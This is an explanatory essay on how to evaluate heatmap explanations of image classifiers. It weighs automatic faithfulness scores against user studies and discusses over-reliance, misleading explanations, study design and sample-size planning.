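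The sensitivity result is harder to explain: with both Grad-CAM and LIME, people made better estimates for categories whose heatmaps were less stable. Kares and colleagues suggest that sensitive maps let people judge how a map reacts to small changes, but participants never saw two slightly different versions of the same picture. The result may be a coincidence, because each score had only 12 values per heatmap method, one for each category, and the analysis allowed for differences between people but not between categories. If the classifier's accuracy happened to be easy to guess for a few categories with unstable maps, instability would appear to improve people's estimates.

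The encouraging results for deletion and the energy pointing game have the same weakness. Colin and colleagues used far more participants and found no benefit from better deletion scores, so it would be unwise to replace user tests with deletion scores based on results from 12 categories.

### What automatic scores can do

The most obvious argument for automatic scores is that tests with users cost more, though how much more depends heavily on who takes part. Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one method on one task costs about $50. That is cheap enough for a final comparison but not for trying a thousand settings of the same method, and a study with radiologists would cost far more. Software can also repeat a test exactly, whereas a new group of people may give a different result.

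A better argument for automatic scores is that users can't tell by looking whether a heatmap is faithful. Petsiuk and colleagues argued that leaving people out of the evaluation makes it fairer to the model, which may rely on cues that no person would think of. A carefully designed deletion test can show that a model's output depends more on the marked pixels than on others, at least for the kind of removal tested. Like the randomisation tests, it can rule out a method before anyone spends money on participants. But it can't show that people will understand the map or do any task better with it.

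Kares and colleagues suggest that guided backpropagation may suit regulatory audits, where faithfulness matters most, because of its automatic scores. But its results in the randomisation tests are mixed, which is a reason not to rely on those scores alone.

User tests can show that a heatmap helps people predict a model better, but when a heatmap doesn't help, the test alone doesn't show why. The heatmap may be unfaithful, or faithful but too complicated to read, or the task may require knowing more than which parts of the image mattered. Colin and colleagues had to use automatic measures to investigate why none of their heatmaps helped with the foxes.

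### Predicting people's responses

Some researchers have tried to build automatic scores from human judgements. For *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024), Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues collected more than 600,000 ratings of explanations for image classifiers from 24 people, then trained a program called PASTA to predict the ratings. On the question of whether an explanation matched how the rater would have explained the label, PASTA's predictions had a correlation of about 0.50 with the most common human rating. The correlation for individual raters was 0.84, although their own votes had helped to decide which rating was most common.

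Even a perfect version of PASTA would predict only plausibility. The researchers showed the danger by adjusting a heatmap method to maximise PASTA's score and ignore the classifier. The resulting maps marked some areas without justification and left out others. PASTA also gave higher scores to large heatmaps, much as people in Zhao and colleagues' experiment forgave colour that spilled over an object's edges.

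*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven automatic scores with 167 people's ratings of 85 counterfactual explanations. These explanations describe a small change to the input that would have changed the model's answer, such as a different smell for a mushroom. Only one score correlated significantly with overall perceived quality, and the correlation was just 0.31. None of the 127 possible combinations of the seven scores predicted the ratings reliably. People preferred explanations with fewer changes for mushrooms, but seemed to prefer more comprehensive ones for predictions about obesity. The study had at most 30 explanations per topic, so it could detect only strong relationships, but a score would need a strong relationship with the ratings to replace tests with users.

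A newer approach replaces the human participants with an AI model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used a language model for forward prediction, which meant predicting how another model would answer an altered question, with or without an explanation of the original answer. Rewriting explanations in more fluent language didn't necessarily improve the predictions, which depended more on the information provided. This is a sensible way to measure what an explanation contains, but people would probably be more swayed by fluency. The doctors in Kayser and colleagues' study agreed too readily with text that read like a radiologist's report.

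Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested 14 AI models as stand-ins for the participants in five earlier studies. They compared how the models and the people ranked different explanations. The rank correlation averaged 0.65, ranging from 0.31 for the worst model to 0.88 for the best. Some of this agreement could be due to chance, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and three items in random order have a correlation of 0.5 or higher with the true order half the time. The studies also covered subjects such as film recommendations and loan applications, and the researchers gave the models importance scores as written numbers, so the results don't show how an AI model would respond to a coloured overlay.

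Kenny and colleagues intend their approach to complement user tests, not replace them. They explain that it should work even if an AI model misjudges how well people do with each explanation, provided its errors are similar enough to keep the explanations in the right order. Suppose people score 64% with one explanation and 61% with another. If the AI model overestimates the first score by 10 points and the second by 12, it predicts 74% and 73%, which is the right order. If it overestimates the second by 15 points instead, it predicts 76% and reverses the order. The method is therefore most reliable when the explanations are very different and have large effects, but two heatmap methods are usually similar and have small effects. In Kares and colleagues' experiment, people's rates of wrong predictions about further pictures differed by only three percentage points between Grad-CAM and LIME.

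## How can a study tell appeal from quality?

Testing a heatmap on people doesn't necessarily measure its quality better than an automatic score does. Ratings measure only the heatmap's appeal, and results from tasks with right and wrong answers can depend on which task is chosen.

### Ratings that reversed with the task

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared the same two kinds of explanation in two experiments. Both used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that decided whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. The explanation was four pictures of meals the AI considered similar for half of the meals, and a list of the main ingredients it had recognised for the other half.

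In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation, then predicted the AI's decision (forward prediction). In the other, 65 people saw the AI's recommendation and explanation, then judged the fat content themselves.

| | Predicting the AI | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trust with similar pictures (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Trust with ingredient lists (out of 5) | 3.40 | 3.68 |
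| Share who preferred similar pictures | 62% | 37% |
| Correct answers when the AI erred, similar pictures | 40% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI erred, ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

People who made decisions preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. The prediction task did not reveal this problem, because people did equally well with both explanations. The ratings in that task happened to favour the explanation that worked better in the decision task, but researchers could learn this only by running the second experiment.

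Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks gave different results because people have to study an explanation to predict what the AI will do, but can ignore it when making a decision. Participants in the prediction task found the ingredient lists more demanding, so decision-makers may have accepted the recommendation without making that effort. The researchers also asked 11 people to think aloud while making the decisions. Eight preferred the similar pictures, like most people in the prediction task, perhaps because talking made them think harder.

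The differences in trust are small, but the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. The finding that explanations raised overall accuracy from 68% to 74% is less secure, because only 19 people saw recommendations without explanations and the analysis treated each person's 24 answers as independent. The explanations were also not heatmaps.

### What a satisfaction scale measures

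*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) includes a questionnaire that researchers can use to measure perceived quality. The paper defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the AI. Users rate their agreement with eight statements from 1 to 5. One says that they understand how the system works. The others say that the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough, complete, useful for their goals and informative about how to use the system, that it shows how accurate the system is, and that it lets them judge when to trust the system. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) uses nearly the same eight statements.

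The final statement measures only whether people believe they can tell when to trust the system, not whether they rely on it appropriately. Participants who accepted most of a model's errors could still strongly agree with the statement.

Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each statement belonged in the scale, and most of the statements got good support. They dropped a ninth statement, about irrelevant details, because it confused people. It was the only statement that a dissatisfied person would agree with, so someone who tends to agree with everything will now get a high score.

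Eight volunteers then rated good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good ones scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. (Eight statements allow at most 40 points, so the volunteers presumably rated all nine.) The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. The test therefore provides little evidence about explanations that look good but are wrong, as unfaithful heatmaps can be.

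Hoffman and colleagues hypothesized that satisfying explanations help people understand an AI, and that understanding leads to appropriate trust and better performance. The journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), includes measures of understanding, reliance and performance as well as satisfaction. Researchers who use only the satisfaction scale are assuming that the hypothesis is true.

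A study can measure what people learn from explanations separately from how satisfied they are. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) did this with 189 people, who had to choose the best ages for claiming US Social Security pensions. After each of ten practice cases, a third of the participants read a useful explanation, for example that someone with a long life ahead should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another third read an empty one, such as that claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits. The rest read none. In a later test without explanations, the average error was 2.52 years for the group given useful explanations, 3.05 for the group given empty ones and 2.87 for the group given none. The first group did significantly better than the second, but the two were about equally satisfied with the AI.

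To support that last claim, Shymanski and colleagues tested whether the satisfaction ratings differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. They did, but the evidence is borderline (p = 0.048), and two of the three statements used to measure satisfaction were about enjoying the AI. For participants' ratings of how much the explanations had helped them, the researchers could show neither a difference nor equivalence.

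Asking users for more kinds of ratings may add little information. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), ratings of satisfaction, trust, completeness and other qualities mostly rose and fell together across 30 scenarios. Improvements on four such ratings may therefore reflect a single improvement.

### Higher trust in less accurate models

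In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) tried to improve heatmaps by changing how the network learns. They trained one network normally and another adversarially, on pictures altered slightly to make the network fail. Adversarial training tends to make gradient maps cleaner. They trained a third network adversarially and added a step that smoothed its internal feature maps.

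The researchers then showed gradient maps from all three networks to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student saw 60 maps, covering 20 pictures, without knowing which network had produced each one. For each map, they rated two statements adapted from the satisfaction scale: that the explanation gave enough information to understand the decision, and that it made them trust the classification. The table compares these ratings with the networks' accuracy on ordinary pictures.

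| Training | Sufficiency (out of 5) | Trust (out of 5) | Accuracy, clothing | Accuracy, small photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.08 | 2.02 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.3% | 80.8% |

The study gives good evidence that the students preferred the cleaner maps. Every student saw all three kinds in random order, and the differences were large. When they compared the maps side by side, 58% chose the smoothed version as easiest to understand. A developer choosing between two equally faithful and useful heatmaps would have good reason to pick the one people like.

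But the study can't show that the extra trust was deserved. The students trusted the smoothed network's classifications more, although it made about twice as many mistakes on ordinary pictures as the normal network. Its accuracy on photographs that had been deliberately tampered with was 53.9%, compared with 4.8% for the normal network, so some users might reasonably prefer it. The maps gave the students no direct information about either kind of accuracy.

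One student wrote that the smoothed map "better matches the object", which is a judgement of plausibility. An automatic faithfulness score for the gradient maps hardly differed between the networks on the two sets of pictures the students saw, ranging from 0.20 to 0.24. Bhusal and colleagues didn't ask the students to make decisions, didn't report ratings separately for right and wrong classifications, and had no uninformative heatmap for comparison. The students might have rated a smooth patch of colour just as highly if it had been drawn over the object without using any network.

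### Designing a test that a heatmap can fail

A sound study starts with a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "Doctors will accept fewer wrong diagnoses with this heatmap." This claim specifies the users, the task and the expected benefit. Kim and colleagues designed HIVE to test such claims because researchers often argued for a method by showing a few good examples.

The task should depend on location, which rules out guessing ages from faces. It also has to leave room for improvement. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes checking this before the experiment. The method compares how well an ideal decision-maker could do using all the information in the input with the best result possible without looking at the input. If the gap is small, no explanation can help much. Researchers can then test people without explanations to find out how much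 of the gap they already close.

An ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from a heatmap, because software computes it from the input and the model, so it adds no information about the correct answer. Heatmaps can help real people only because people overlook things. Guo and colleagues reanalysed Bansal and colleagues' review experiments and found that the explanations contained almost no useful information that people weren't already using. They argue that their method would have predicted the disappointing results, but they already knew the results when they applied it.

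Participants also need to know what counts as a good decision. According to *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024), researchers can't call participants' decisions poor based on information the participants never received. For example, a doctor who thinks that missing a cancer is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan will reject many predictions that a patient has no cancer. If the researchers count both mistakes equally without saying so, this caution will look like bad judgement. Researchers should tell participants how often the model is right and how heavily each kind of mistake counts.

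The researchers then randomly assign people to four conditions:

| What participants see | Why the condition is needed |
|---|---|
| The picture alone | To find out whether the AI helps at all |
| The picture and the prediction | To measure what the prediction contributes without a heatmap |
| The picture, the prediction and the genuine heatmap | To measure what the heatmap adds |
| The picture, the prediction and an uninformative heatmap | To find out whether the heatmap's content matters |

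The first condition keeps a study from counting a small gain as a success when people would do better without the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did no better than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of another experiment shows why the fourth condition matters. People had to identify fake hotel reviews. Highlighting words with LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Without the random highlights, the researchers would have credited LIME with the whole gain.

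An uninformative heatmap used for comparison should have the same colours, smoothness and coverage as the genuine one. It should also look plausible, because people may reject a heatmap that highlights random patches of wall simply for looking odd. A map of the picture's most eye-catching areas, like the control in Colin and colleagues' experiments, would be suitable. If users do no better with the genuine heatmap than with this one, they are probably gaining nothing from what the genuine one reveals about the model.

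Researchers should include enough wrong predictions to measure over-reliance. A model that is right 95% of the time makes only about two mistakes in 40 pictures, so researchers may need to add more pictures that it gets wrong. They should then tell participants the proportion of wrong predictions in the experiment and recalculate overall accuracy using the model's normal error rate.

Researchers also have to decide whether participants learn the correct answer after each case. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' review. Explanations were associated with better joint performance when participants received this feedback, and with worse performance when they didn't. The studies differed in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that feedback caused the difference. Still, results from participants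 who learn the answer within seconds may not apply to a radiologist who won't learn the diagnosis for months.

Forward prediction is a useful addition because it shows whether people have learned anything about the model. It should come after the decisions, since it might otherwise lead participants to study the heatmaps more closely than they normally would. The researchers should hide the heatmaps of the test pictures, as Colin and colleagues did. Ratings can come last, but they are still worth collecting because people may refuse to use a tool they dislike.

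### A heatmap that raises accuracy and over-reliance

The following invented example shows why researchers need separate results for right and wrong predictions. Suppose users decide whether to accept each of a model's predictions. Without a heatmap, they accept 85% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. With a heatmap, they accept 92% and 65%. A decision is correct if the user accepts a right prediction or rejects a wrong one. If the model is right 80% of the time, users' accuracy is

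$$\begin{aligned}
\text{without a heatmap:}\quad & 0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 78\% \\
\text{with a heatmap:}\quad & 0.8 \times 0.92 + 0.2 \times 0.35 = 80.6\%
\end{aligned}$$

A paper that reported only these two figures would conclude that the heatmap helps. If the same people use a model that is right half the time, and accept its predictions at the same rates, the result is the opposite:

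$$\begin{aligned}
\text{without a heatmap:}\quad & 0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5 \times 0.50 = 67.5\% \\
\text{with a heatmap:}\quad & 0.5 \times 0.92 + 0.5 \times 0.35 = 63.5\%
\end{aligned}$$

In both cases, over-reliance has grown from 50% to 65%. The heatmap hasn't made users better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, since their sensitivity, on the scale used for HIVE, is about 1.0 with or without it. It has only made them more willing to accept predictions, which raises their accuracy when the model is right more than about 68% of the time. Even with the better model, someone who accepted every prediction without looking would be right 80% of the time, almost as often as the users with heatmaps.

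The heatmap could also do harm with the more accurate model if that model's mistakes are serious. In 1,000 cases, the heatmap makes users accept 56 more right predictions and 30 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong prediction does more than about 1.9 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, users would be better off without the heatmap. For a missed cancer, the ratio could easily be much higher.

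Now suppose people with an uninformative heatmap accept 91% of the right predictions and 64% of the wrong ones. The researchers could then conclude that nearly all of the change came from showing any heatmap at all, rather than from the information it gave about the model.

### How many people, and what to decide in advance

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two acceptance rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly this many independent judgements in each group:

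$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

To detect a rise in over-reliance from 50% to 65%, researchers need $n$ to be about 167 judgements of wrong predictions. Judgements by the same person are not independent, since some people accept nearly everything. If each person judges $m$ wrong predictions, and the correlation between one person's judgements is $\rho$, researchers should multiply $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 20 wrong predictions per person and a correlation of 0.1, they need about 480 judgements, or 25 people, per group. To detect a rise from 50% to 55%, they need about 230 people per group.

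The genuine and uninformative heatmaps may well differ by only a few points, so researchers should usually base the size of the study on this comparison. They should also use many different pictures, because a result from ten photographs may depend on quirks of those ten.

Preregistration means publishing the main comparison, the number of participants and the rules for excluding people before collecting any data. Otherwise, researchers can try several analyses and report the most flattering one. If they make 20 independent comparisons and none reflects a real effect, they still have a 64% chance of at least one significant result.

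Researchers should also state in advance the largest difference they would consider too small to matter. A study may find no significant difference between two heatmaps because it had too few participants. An equivalence test, like the one Shymanski and colleagues used for satisfaction, can show whether the difference is small enough to ignore.

### Three levels of evaluation

Not every heatmap warrants such a large study. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish three levels of evaluation, which differ in cost and in how closely they resemble real use.

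*Functionally grounded* evaluation uses automatic scores instead of participants. It suits early-stage methods, types of explanation that user studies have already validated, and situations where experiments on people would be unethical. For example, researchers could run a randomisation test on a new heatmap method before paying anyone to look at the maps.

*Human-grounded* evaluation gives people a simplified task. It suits general questions, such as whether people can understand an explanation under time pressure, and researchers can recruit lay people when experts are scarce. Forward prediction is one such task. Another is choosing the better of two explanations, as Bhusal and colleagues asked people to do, but this measures only appeal. A human-grounded study can therefore involve hundreds of people without measuring whether the explanations are useful.

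*Application-grounded* evaluation tests the intended users, such as doctors making diagnoses, on all or part of the real task. It costs the most and provides the strongest evidence, so it is worth the expense when the heatmap is meant for important decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the software's explanations with ones written by people, which gives an idea of how much a good explanation could help.

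They also say that the three levels should inform each other. The simplified task should keep the essential features of the real one, and an automatic score should predict how people perform. Buçinca and colleagues' results show how easily a simplified task can fail to match the real one. Their two tasks used the same photographs and nearly the same explanations, but led to different conclusions about which explanation was better.

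*Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) suggests separately measuring an explanation's actual properties, users' perceptions of them and users' experience with the system, then studying how the three affect each other. This could show, for example, whether users notice that one heatmap is more faithful than another.

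### Cost, recruitment and pleasing falsehoods

Few researchers test explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and could confirm such a test in only 128 (0.7%). They checked only papers whose title or abstract contained phrases such as "user evaluation", so they must have missed some. They cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five included tests with users. The true share probably lies between these figures, but even one in five is low for research meant to explain AI to people.

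Cost is a common reason for avoiding user studies, and Buçinca and colleagues agree that realistic tasks are expensive and could slow research down. But their own decision task didn't cost much more than their prediction task. At the rates they reported, they paid participants about $565 for the decision task and $400 for the prediction task. Researchers can also run cheaper tests of a heatmap before paying for specialists, and abandon it if it fails.

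Results also depend on who takes part. Suh and colleagues found that many studies used college students to test tools meant for doctors, pilots or security experts, and that 13 of the 128 papers didn't report the number of participants. Some studies only asked people whether they thought a method was explainable. No sample can represent every user, so researchers should say whom their claim is about and recruit those people. Bhusal and colleagues' graduate students are reasonable stand-ins for developers, but not for patients. If a tool is meant for both specialists and generalists, the study needs enough of each to report their results separately, since radiologists and other physicians have responded differently to the same explanations.

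*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) raises a more fundamental objection, that testing explanations on people may reward persuasion. It distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user. People tend to trust and understand explanations that match their expectations, so persuasive ones may score better. The problem could grow as researchers publish the methods that score best and others imitate them. The danger seems real. In an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, cited by Buçinca and colleagues, people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when its explanations were misleading as when they were truthful.

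Herman suggests two steps. Researchers would first produce the most faithful explanation they can and check it with automatic measures, then simplify it for users and test the result on people. For a heatmap, they could compute the full map, then measure how much faithfulness they lose by blurring it or hiding weak values. This would make the compromise between faithfulness and simplicity visible, but it depends on automatic measures of faithfulness that have serious flaws.

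Herman's objection applies mainly to studies that count trust, satisfaction or agreement as success. In the design described here, a persuasive but false heatmap would make people accept more wrong predictions, and this would show up in the separate results. Some unfaithful heatmaps could still pass. For example, a map that always marks the most prominent object might help people find a tumour in every test picture, even though the model was using a label at the edge of the scan. Researchers therefore also need to check the heatmap against the model.
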